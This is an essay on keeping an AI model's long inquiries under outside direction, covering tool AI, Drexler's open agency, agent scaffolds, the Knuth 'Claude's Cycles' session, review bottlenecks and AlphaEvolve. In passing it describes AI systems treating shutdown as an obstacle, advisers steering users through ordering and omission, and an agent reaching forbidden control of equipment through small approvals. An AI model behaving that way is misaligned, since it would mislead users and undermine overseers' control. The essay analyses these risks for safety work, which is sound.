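# Directing an AI Model's Inquiry from Outside: Human Direction, Scaffolds, Task Decomposition and Orchestrators

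## What directing an inquiry involves, and the proposal to do it from outside

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text to produce text in response to text. When such a model is used for a long investigation, it can direct the work itself, searching, reading and testing until it judges the job done. Engineers call a system of this kind an *agent*. Alternatively, a person, a program, a plan that splits the task into parts, or a second model can direct the work from outside, while the first model only answers the questions it is given. This second arrangement has long appealed to people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, because a system that only answers questions seems to have no aims of its own. Whether that is true depends on what directing an inquiry involves, which an ordinary investigation can illustrate.

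Suppose a plant makes circuit boards, and the share that passes the final test has dropped from 96 to 91 per cent in six weeks. An engineer has to find out why. She first chooses *the next question*, which is whether the boards got worse or someone recalibrated the tester. The tester turns out to be fine, so she chooses *what to look at* next and pulls the records of the two assembly lines with most of the failures. Comparing batches of solder paste would take three days in the laboratory and reading the humidity log would take an hour, and she must decide *how much effort to spend* on each before she knows which matters. She then notices that failures cluster on the night shift. The records don't show whether this is a lead or a coincidence, so she has to decide *what counts as progress*. Later she finds that the old board designs never got worse. A new design with tighter tolerances entered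 production and lowered the average, so she has to *restate the problem*, from "what broke?" to "why does the new design fail more often?" A trial run with a different paste brings most of the new boards within tolerance, and she must decide *when to stop* without knowing whether another month of work would turn up a second cause.

These six choices are the control decisions of an inquiry. Answering a question within it, such as how humidity affects solder paste, takes knowledge and skill but doesn't direct the inquiry. Some of the choices are much easier to hand over than others. A plant manager can write a stopping rule before the work starts, such as stopping at 95 per cent or after ten working days. But nobody could have specified in advance that the question itself would have to change, because the reason for changing it only emerged in the second week.

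### Why long tasks seem to need a push

If the engineer had met this fault before, she would have gone straight to the paste out of habit. Habit isn't enough for novel problems. According to one argument about advanced AI, any capable problem-solver handles these with what the argument's proponents call the thinking loop. It proposes a plan, predicts the result, and judges whether that result is good enough. If it isn't, the solver repeats the loop with a changed plan. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the components that carry out these three steps are called the actor, the model and the critic. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns all three. A language model has no such separate components, but it can carry out the same steps in turn in the reasoning it writes before an answer.

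The critic has the most influence on where the loop ends up, because the actor can propose any plan but the loop keeps only those whose results the critic scores well.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains the connection between long tasks and goals in terms of behaviour. He argues that the world holds too many surprises for anyone to write a plan that covers them all, so success on a long task depends on returning to the target after each setback. If the engineer went after something new at every obstacle, she would never find the fault. In his behavioural sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. When the supplier refuses to release its batch data, the engineer tests the paste herself, and when the laboratory has no free slot, she sends samples elsewhere. An observer could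 see that she wants the cause found without knowing anything about her feelings.

So the definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside a system, and a system can meet it to a greater or lesser degree. A plainer name for the same pattern is *outcome-seeking*. Soares is worried because he also claims, with less argument, that the target a system pursues may not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its users asked for. A system that is very good at getting around obstacles, and whose target is slightly wrong, might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

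It is easy to slide from this into saying that any system which reasons well about goals must have some. Working out what would raise the yield is one thing and working to raise it is another. Ask a good process engineer how someone could wreck the yield without anyone noticing, and she will give an excellent answer and then go back to repairing it. A similar test works for a model: change the question. If the model reasons as well about lowering the yield as about raising it, and does neither unless someone asks, its reasoning follows the prompt, and it has shown no pull of its own in either direction. Chess programs sit awkwardly in between. On the board a strong program reaches checkmate whatever its opponent tries, which is wanting of a sort. Tip the board over and it does nothing, because its search doesn't extend beyond the rules of the game. The argument for danger needs the tendency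 to pursue outcomes in the world, and the ability to reason about them doesn't supply it by definition. (Training might supply it in practice.)

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical still. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states, and that attributing a goal to a system only reports how well some formal model fits it. This is a fair warning against loose claims about what an AI "really" wants. It is less of a problem for a comparison that specifies the target and the obstacle beforehand, such as removing the supplier's data and checking whether the system finds another way to the cause.

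### The reply: keep the loop, but put it elsewhere

One can accept nearly all of this, including that novel problems need the loop and that long tasks need something that keeps returning to the target, without concluding that the language model has to fill that role.

Imagine that the plant writes a short program to run the inquiry. The program prompts a language model for ten possible causes of the fall in yield. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, it requests a prediction of what the batch records would look like if, say, the fourth cause were right. It compares each prediction with the records, discards the causes that fail, and requests more if none is left. After forty calls, or once a single cause accounts for four-fifths of the failures, it stops and prints the result. Every part of the thinking loop has taken place. The model supplied the proposals and predictions one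 answer at a time, and had nothing further to do after each answer. A few lines of code kept the inquiry going. Anybody at the plant can read them, and the engineer can change the target by editing one line.

The model in this arrangement is the *worker model*, and whatever chooses its next question is the *external loop*. Proponents hope the worker model can be *undriven*, meaning that it answers each request and doesn't steer towards any result beyond that answer. If so, a user could get long, difficult thinking without anyone building a mind that pursues anything.

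The idea is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the research group that later became Soares's institute. He criticised the group for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the notion of "tool AI" to a discussion he had in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the group. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route changes a setting and looks at another, and the software has no reason to trick her into accepting the first.

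Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given existing data *D*. The agent then executes *A*. The tool instead displays a summary of the calculation, including what *A* is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions score well. The tool has no instruction to make *P* large in the world. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in most software, so they can leave out the instruction to execute. He also expected, though not with high confidence, that intelligence in general can be separated in this way, with actions considered and scored before any are carried out.

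Critics had told him that good scoring needs data and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He proposed holding *D* fixed, perhaps while allowing a short list of safe lookups. If more data would help, the tool reports what it would collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. They can drop some of these reviews once experience shows that the steps work as intended.

That design makes sense for one well-posed question, but the engineer's inquiry takes dozens of questions, and *P* changes halfway through. This difficulty doesn't arise in route planning because the driver already knows where she wants to go. Karnofsky's tool leaves nearly all the direction to the user, which is fine when the task needs little of it.

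Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses larger tasks. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services. In this account, agents are one class of product among others, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler's worked example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns sketches and wishes into an informal concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification, going back and forth as the aims become clearer. The core of the system repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. It can also store good designs in a library for reuse. Finished designs are then screened and compared with competing designs before anyone builds them.

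The core of that system is the thinking loop, with its steps open to view. Drexler points out that human engineers organise design in much the same way, and that a single opaque agent would still have to carry out all these tasks internally, so he argues that opening up the process adds no complexity. It also lets him say that no component has the job of optimising the state of the world, since the design generator just makes designs and the scorer just scores them.

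Drexler also had an answer to the problem of an adviser that steers its client. If developers optimise an adviser for the results that follow its advice, its score depends roughly on the chance that the client acts on the advice multiplied by the value of the result if she does. The adviser can then raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Drexler would have developers optimise only the second factor, the expected value of the result *given* that the client acts. This doesn't depend on how likely she is to act, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating her. He applied the same thought to strategy, where a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options for people to choose among. But the argument covers only what developers aim for, and Drexler himself warned that competition for users may favour advisers whose messages appeal over those whose advice is good.

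In 2023 Drexler recast the scheme around language models and called it the *open agency* model. People supply the goals as prompts, and generative models respond with many different plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare and evaluate the plans to inform the choice. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small increments, each with a budget and a schedule, and independent monitors guide the revision of the plan as results come in. He contrasts this with a single agent, which holds the goals and plans internally, perhaps out of sight, and also acts on them. He allows that a single agent may work well for playing a board game or driving a car. Open agency suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already divide the labour and hold one another to account.

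Drexler notes that his scheme defines roles without limiting how capable the system filling each one may be, so a very powerful model could fill any or all of them. This answers the objection that the scheme works only with weak components. But the scheme alone doesn't ensure that humans make the choices. Even with the work divided into many roles, if a trained model compares the options and chooses among them, that model is making the control decisions.

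The most recent versions of the proposal focus on the worker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed from the outset without agency. It forms causal theories to explain its observations and assigns probabilities to answers to questions, and it has no lasting goals that could drive a plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states the division of labour more explicitly than its predecessors. It puts agency in code that people can read and audit, or in human procedures, while the predictor stays indifferent to the consequences of its answers. The whole system can still search the web or query a database, because the code orders those steps under written criteria. This is probably the best form of the reply available. However, the paper does not cover the design of an agent with full use of tools, so the part of the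 proposal closest to the factory inquiry remains a sketch.

### Who steers in working systems

Engineers have meanwhile built systems of both kinds, mostly to reduce cost and improve reliability. Every language model that does useful work is surrounded by ordinary software, the *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools such as a search engine, and keeps track of the state of the work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says that the harness also determines what the model sees and what it can do. When there are several models, the harness also selects which one acts next.

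A scaffold is therefore present no matter who directs the inquiry. In a self-directed agent, the scaffold also runs a loop, but on each turn it gives the model the latest results and carries out the next step the model chooses. In the factory program, the code fixed each step before the model saw anything. When a system splits its work across several model calls, the component that divides the work and combines the results is the *orchestrator*. It may be a page of code or another trained model, and the two raise rather different concerns.

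*Building effective agents* (December 2024), a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents in a way that many engineers now follow. In a *workflow*, code written in advance determines how the work moves through models and tools. In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and tool use. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can foresee the number of steps. By that advice, an agent should handle the plant's inquiry, at least until someone knows what the problem is.

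The distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic classifies a system as a workflow when a central model breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to other models and combines the results. But according to the guide, the central model chooses the subtasks based on the particular input, so they aren't fixed beforehand. Code prescribes the overall sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, and a model makes the decisions within it. Whether such a system directs the inquiry "from outside" therefore depends on which model one is considering.

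In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, systems that find and repair faults in software, and compared them on 12 dimensions. One dimension is the *loop driver*, meaning who or what decides what happens next, which he calls arguably the most fundamental distinction.

| Who drives the loop | Systems | What comes from outside | What the model decides |
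|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Aider | The files, the searches and each new request | The edits to the code |
| The scaffold | Agentless, AutoCodeRover | The order of the stages | Matters within a stage |
| Scaffold and model | Prometheus | The moves from one stage to the next | Which tools to use within a stage |
| The model | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent | The tools and the limits | Which tool to use next, and where to look |

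Nine of the 13 projects leave the exploring to the model. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 70 open-source projects, about 60 per cent of which use some form of the loop in which the model picks each next step. Neither count is weighted by how many people use each project, and Rombaut left out commercial products whose code he could not inspect. Still, self-direction looks like the usual choice among developers who publish their code.

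The table gives each system one label for six decisions, so it leaves out some of what the code does. In Aider, the model cannot run a search or open a file that the user has not supplied. But once the model has written an edit, Aider's scaffold runs the tests and, if they fail, sends the errors back for another try, up to a fixed number of times. Within that loop, the scaffold rather than the user decides what counts as progress and when to stop. The table lists Moatless Tools as model-driven, and its model does select the tools. But it can also run under a search program that keeps a tree of partial attempts, scores each from −100 to 100, and uses the scores and the number of visits to choose which attempt to extend. That program decides how much effort each approach receives. Even in the simplest model-driven systems, the model only shares the decision to stop, since the loop ends when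 the model signals that it has finished or when the budget runs out.

Earlier studies of coding agents at work had found that locating the fault is the main bottleneck. Rombaut also notes that Aider avoids this bottleneck by shifting the difficulty to the user, who has to pick the files and is responsible for any mistake in choosing them.

The same may be true of outcome-seeking. If the supplier's data disappeared, the plant's program might ask the model for another way to test the paste, and ask again when that way failed. The whole system would then keep coming back to the yield, even though no single answer from the model does. For each kind of external loop, we have to ask whether it has removed outcome-seeking or moved it to the person, the code, the orchestrator or the way one answer leads to the next question. Drexler and his critics have disagreed about this for systems of services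 as a whole.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high capability without agency is possible in theory, but identifies the economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant force towards autonomy. The strength of that pressure depends on how much slower, more expensive or worse an inquiry becomes when the model may answer the questions but not choose them.

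## A person who chooses each next question

In the simplest external loop, a person asks the worker model a question, judges its answer, and decides what to ask next, as when planning a holiday with a chatbot. This arrangement is attractive for safety because the model does nothing between questions and the person can end the inquiry by closing the window. But she very often gets her next question from the model's last answer.

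### Choosing from the model's list

Suppose the plant's engineer asks the model what could have lowered the yield. The model lists solder paste, humidity, oven temperature, a bad batch of components and operator error, with a full paragraph on solder paste and a line on each of the others. She asks about paste. The model explains how paste ages and suggests two tests, the cheaper one first. She runs that test and reports the result, which the model describes as consistent with degraded paste.

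Formally, she made every decision. She picked the topic, ordered the test and could have stopped at any point. But the model wrote the list she picked from and put paste at the top. By naming the easy test first, it largely determined how much effort she would put in, and its comment on the result gave her a view of what counts as progress. The real cause, the new board design, was never on the list, so she can choose it only if she thinks of it without the list's help.

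This can happen even if the model has no goal of its own, because any list puts some things first and leaves others out. The problem gets worse if developers have trained the model on whether users follow its advice, which was Drexler's worry about advisers, because ordering and omission are easy ways to steer a reader. Omission is harder to catch, because nothing in the conversation shows her that a suggestion is missing.

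She can partly defend herself. She can ask the same question in several fresh conversations and merge the lists, ask for the causes in alphabetical order, or show the list to a colleague who knows the line and ask what is missing, though all of this takes time. She can easily keep control over which problem to work on and when to stop, but she has much less control over the next question than she appears to have.

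### Who did what in "Claude's Cycles"

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such collaboration. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* when he ran into a problem that he couldn't solve in several weeks of work.

The problem concerns a cube of *m*³ points, each labelled with three coordinates *i*, *j* and *k* that run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by one, with *m* − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to sort all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, and each round trip has 27 steps. Knuth had solved that case and wanted a general rule for every *m* above 2. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for each *m*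 from 4 to 16, so a general rule seemed likely to exist. Stappers then gave the problem, in Knuth's exact wording, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could write and run its own test programs.

Claude started by restating the problem as choosing, at each point, which tour leaves by which arrow. It tried simple formulas, which failed, and then brute force on the smallest case, which was too slow because six possibilities at each of 27 points give about 10²¹ combinations. At exploration 15 it noted that every arrow raises the sum *i* + *j* + *k* by one (again counting round from *m* − 1 to 0), so the points fall into layers that every tour must pass through in turn. Random search then found solutions for particular small values of *m*, but no rule, and after exploration 25 Claude concluded in its notes that it needed "pure math". In exploration 27 it came close, with three tours that clashed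 at only 3(*m* − 1) of the *m*³ points, but in exploration 29 it showed that this approach could not work. Claude then went back to a solution that random search had found ten explorations earlier, and noticed that in each layer the choice depended on a single coordinate. In exploration 31 it turned this into a short program, which produced valid tours for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The session had lasted about an hour.

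Stappers ran the program for every odd *m* from 3 to 101 without a failure. This was strong evidence but not a proof, so Knuth wrote one. For the first tour, he observed that *i* changes only when the coordinate sum is 0 and *j* = *m* − 1. The tour therefore visits all its points with one value of *i* in a single run before moving to the next value, and the proof must show that each run covers all *m*² of its points. In the run with *i* = 0, *k* increases by 2 each time the tour returns to layer 0. Repeatedly adding 2 modulo *m* reaches every value only if *m* is odd, which it is here. Knuth handled the other runs and the other two tours similarly. He also showed that exactly 760 decompositions of this general type work for all odd *m*, of which Claude had found one.

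| Decision | Who made it, by Knuth's account |
|---|---|
| The problem | Knuth, in wording that Stappers passed on unchanged |
| The next question | Claude, through 31 explorations; Stappers, when he asked it to go on to even *m* |
| What to look at | Claude |
| How much effort to spend | Claude on each approach; Stappers on the session as a whole |
| What counts as progress | Claude along the way; Stappers in the final test |
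| When to restate the problem | Claude, several times |
| When to stop | Stappers, who accepted the odd case as solved and gave up on the even one |

Stappers had told Claude to write up each exploration in a plan file before starting the next, and had to remind it after every two or three programs. When random errors halted the session, he restarted it and lost some earlier results. Claude had found solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8, but no rule for even values of *m*. Stappers asked it to continue, but called off the search when it eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. The even case was still open when Knuth revised his note on 2 March 2026.

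Some mathematical hints may have gone unrecorded, because the note isn't a transcript. Knuth mentions that Stappers gave "guidance/coaching" but quotes only his instruction about record-keeping. If the account is roughly complete, a person was present throughout but chose almost none of the next questions. The session kept returning to the same target after thirty explorations had failed to reach it, which is outcome-seeking in the behavioural sense. Some of that persistence came from Stappers, who restarted the work after each crash, but the model changed the approach itself. This was a self-directed agent with an attentive supervisor, so it would be a mistake to cite the session as evidence of what an undriven model can do when a person steers.

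### The price of ten minutes' thought

Stappers had a practical reason not to choose each exploration himself. The 31 explorations took about an hour, or roughly two minutes each. If he had stopped to think for ten minutes after each one, he would have added about five hours.

The delay a person adds is clearer in a longer inquiry. Suppose an inquiry takes 100 steps, the model needs 5 minutes for each, and a person spends 10 minutes after each step reading the answer and choosing what comes next. The inquiry takes 500 minutes (8.3 hours) unattended and 1,500 minutes (25 hours) with the person, which is three times as long. If the model were ten times faster, the inquiry would take 50 minutes unattended and 17.5 hours with the person, which is 21 times as long. The person's work would take up about 95 per cent of those 17.5 hours. In general, *n* steps take *n*(*a* + *h*) minutes, where *a*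 is the model's time per step and *h* is the person's, so this inquiry would take 16.7 hours even if the model answered instantly.

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't come to take up most of the total time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a clear example at Anthropic, where human code review is becoming the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

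The ten-minute figure is an assumption. The fast inquiry would take 2.5 hours if the person spent one minute on each answer, or ten minutes after every tenth step. But a person who only glances at each answer can do little more than veto, and checking in after every tenth step leaves the other nine choices to the model.

Businesses under time pressure seem to make both savings at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. By April 2026, the developers were producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer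 had about twice the load.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

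The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss slower kinds of damage. The evidence also comes from a single company that was keen on AI, set no cap on tool budgets, and let developers choose when to start using the tools. Reviewing finished code is a different job from choosing the next question, but it puts the same pressure on the person. This company kept pace by sending work around its reviewers, who had not become any faster.

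### How much direction people still supply

Interactive coding has the most data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per user prompt.

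So people still choose the broad direction, though the 70 per cent figure probably overstates their role a little. A classifier that lists the decisions in a transcript can count a choice between two approaches as the user's even when Claude proposed both, and it cannot count a third approach that nobody mentioned. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

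The evidence from inside the AI companies is similar, and also weak, because the companies measure themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet in the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This shows that people were needed but not how much they contributed, because the count treats a one-line correction and a complete change of plan alike. OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write, and that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026)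 describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

Anthropic published its own index in the same month. It rates the company's AI research work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

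Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human. Staff presumably look at the results of their own agents too, so those cases aren't the only human supervision, but nobody reads the agents' work step by step.

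METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to an outside check when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. Anthropic could redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of it on trust. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details would help others go faster.

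Scientists elsewhere seem to keep the choice of questions largely to themselves. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, forming ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2 per cent of scientists' sessions with Claude and 2.1 per cent of those with Claude Code. Researchers spend about 7.1 per cent of their working time on it. Data analysis took up a larger share of sessions (33.7 per cent with Claude and 48.1 per cent with Claude Code) than of working time (27.6 per cent). These comparisons are rough, because a share of sessions is not the same unit as a share of hours.

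People may still be choosing the next question because they are better at it, or out of habit. gentic.news reports a comparison by Anthropic of who picked the better next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The result depends heavily on which moments Anthropic compared and who did the scoring, and choosing a good next step is a smaller task than choosing a good problem. gentic.news still lists choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends as human strengths. But if the 64 per cent is even roughly right, a person who insists on choosing every step will sometimes make the research worse as well as slower.

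### Seeing one step at a time

Another objection to this kind of direction is that someone who approves steps one by one can find each of them reasonable without knowing where they lead. Suppose the model asks the engineer for the line's records, then for the supplier's data, then for permission to adjust the oven for a trial, and then to run the trial at night when the line is quiet. She agrees each time, for good reasons. The model now controls the oven on an unstaffed shift, which she would have refused if asked outright.

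The usual reply is that the person directing the model should see the whole plan before any of it is carried out, as she would with Karnofsky's tool or under the open agency model. An engineer who sees the four requests together can strike out the night shift. She can also ask what each step is meant to find out, which makes it easier to notice later if the work has strayed from that purpose. Where somebody can foresee the steps, as with a trial on a production line, this seems to me to answer the objection as stated.

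An inquiry is harder to plan in advance. If Stappers had demanded a full plan before the first exploration, Claude could have listed simple formulas, brute force and perhaps random search. It could not have listed the step that solved the problem, because that step came from observing a solution that didn't exist until exploration 20. Soares's point about surprises applies to plans that people approve as well as to plans that machines follow. At most, the engineer can see a plan that holds until the next surprise, and then a new plan.

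That is still much better than approving single steps. Suppose the 100-step inquiry needs eight plans, and she spends 45 minutes on each. With the fast model, the inquiry takes just under 7 hours, compared with 17.5 if she approves every step, and she can see much better where it is going. But she leaves the details between plans to the model, and she still depends on it to describe its plan fully. How much this matters depends on what the steps do. Claude's thirty unsuccessful explorations were all computations, and a wrong turn wasted only a few minutes. A person can let that kind of work run and save her attention for steps that change something outside the computer.

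Whole plans also require her to know what she wants from them, and users often cannot specify all their subgoals in advance. Knuth asked for a decomposition that works for every *m* above 2. Once he had one for odd *m*, he wanted to know how many others there were and whether any of them was nicer. He could hardly have asked those questions in his original request. Similarly, the engineer won't learn that she cares about the new design's tolerances until the old designs turn out to be fine. This is a strong reason to keep the user available during a long inquiry, because only she can say whether a discovery has changed what she wants.

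A person's knowledge of the field also limits how much of the inquiry she can direct. Where she has no view about a subgoal, the model has to fill one in or stop and ask, and a user who doesn't know the field may be unable to answer. In Anthropic's coding sessions, users rated as novices at the task achieved success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of cases, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. Claude rated both the expertise and the outcomes, and experts may differ from novices in other ways, although the comparison holds the type and estimated value of the work constant. The gap narrows sharply above the novice level, so a person can direct a model through a subject without mastering it, but she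 needs to know enough to tell when an answer has left something out.

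## A hand-written program that runs the search

A program can pick the next question in a fraction of a second, which removes most of the delay that a person adds, but somebody has to specify how it will pick before the work starts. The plant's forty-call program was a simplified example. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is a working system of this kind.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) improves computer programs by a procedure modelled on natural selection. Ordinary code repeatedly picks a parent program from a store. A language model suggests a change to the parent, and the code runs and scores the changed version. Versions that score well become parents themselves. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that scores any candidate, and can also provide background reading. The method applies to more than software, because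 a program can also build a mathematical object or decide which computer in a data centre should take the next job.

### The loop, line by line

The core of AlphaEvolve's loop is six lines of code. The version below puts them in plainer terms and adds a beginning, a budget and an end.

```
1  store = [starting program, with its score]
2  while some of the budget is left:
3      parent, examples = choose programs from the store
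4      prompt = template + background + parent + examples + scores
5      change = the worker model's answer to the prompt
6      child = the parent with the change applied
7      score = evaluate(child)
8      if the selection rule accepts the child: add it to the store
9  return the highest-scoring program in the store
```

Only line 5 uses the worker model. The model's prompt contains one program to improve and a few earlier ones with their scores, and the model returns a block of old code and the new code that should replace it. The model gets the result of its suggestion only if line 3 happens to pick the resulting program for a later prompt.

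Lines 3 and 8 do more than keep the top scorer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, explains that only correct, highly ranked programs return to the store, and that the ranking balances the score against variety in features such as program length. AlphaEvolve's store draws on two techniques for maintaining variety. One, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into bins by such features and keeps the best in each bin, so a long, unusual program with a middling score can survive if nothing else in its bin scores higher. The other evolves several populations side by side, so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. Without these techniques, the search would tend to keep refining the first decent idea it found.

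| Control decision | Where the program makes it |
|---|---|
| The next question | Line 3 picks the program to improve; line 4 words the request |
| What to look at | Lines 3 and 4 pick the earlier programs and background that the model sees |
| How much effort to spend | Line 2 caps the whole search; limits inside line 7 cap each candidate |
| What counts as progress | Lines 7 and 8 |
| When to stop | Line 2 |
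| When to restate the problem | No line |

The limits inside line 7 matter because scoring a candidate can take far more computing than asking the model for one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. A user can therefore set tests of increasing difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the tests that need the most computing only if it does well on the earlier ones.

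The table overstates the program's control, since its "next question" is nearly always "How could this be better?" If the plant used such a loop, the model would choose between solder paste and humidity as part of its answer. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, the model rewrote the optimiser, added random noise and invented new penalty terms over 15 successive changes. For many mathematical problems, the model writes a search procedure instead of proposing the object itself. The procedure then has a fixed time (1,000 seconds, say) to look for a better object, so one answer from the model can set off millions of trials. The model doesn't decide whether an idea was any good or whether the search pursues it further.

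To test whether the loop does more than ask the same question many times, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the original starting program on every call. It did clearly worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The curves average only three runs, but the gap is wide. Some of the system's ability therefore comes from accumulating results in the store, outside the model. The method also seems to work in other systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

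AlphaEvolve got good results from a worker model that made one suggestion at a time. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Novikov and colleagues also report that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method, from 1969, needs 49.

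### The objective is in the scoring code

In the matrix problem, the scoring code sets the aim of the search. To score a candidate, `evaluate` runs it from several random starting points and records the fewest multiplications it reached and the share of starts that reached that number. The share lets the search measure progress even when the fewest multiplications hasn't improved. Before checking the answer, the code also rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the method is exact. The prompt also includes a request, in ordinary English, for near-whole numbers, but only the code determines which candidates enter the store.

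In a fixed search program, the evaluator and the selection rule determine what the search aims for. If someone put a minus sign in front of the score in line 7, the model would be unchanged and might well keep suggesting sensible improvements, since it learned in training what good code looks like. But the selection rule would discard those improvements and build on the model's mistakes, and after a few thousand calls the store would hold very bad programs.

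As with the plant's program, an engineer can read and edit the target, which helps anyone worried about hidden aims. Two of AlphaEvolve's options weaken that advantage. Users can have a separate language model grade qualities that are hard to code, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grade to the score. That part of the objective then depends on a trained model's judgement, which an engineer cannot inspect by reading the code. The worker model can also suggest instructions for its own future prompts, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a second store and evolves alongside the programs. The evaluator still determines which instructions survive, but the model helps to write the prompts that direct it. Novikov and colleagues got worse results on the matrix problem with this option off, which gives users a reason to leave it on.

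People also steer the search through the prompt. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including one about Nikodym sets. In two dimensions, a Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite *q* by *q* grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many of the *q*² points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The mathematicians then told it that, for the grids they were studying, a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is far more when *q* is large, but they didn't say how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number.

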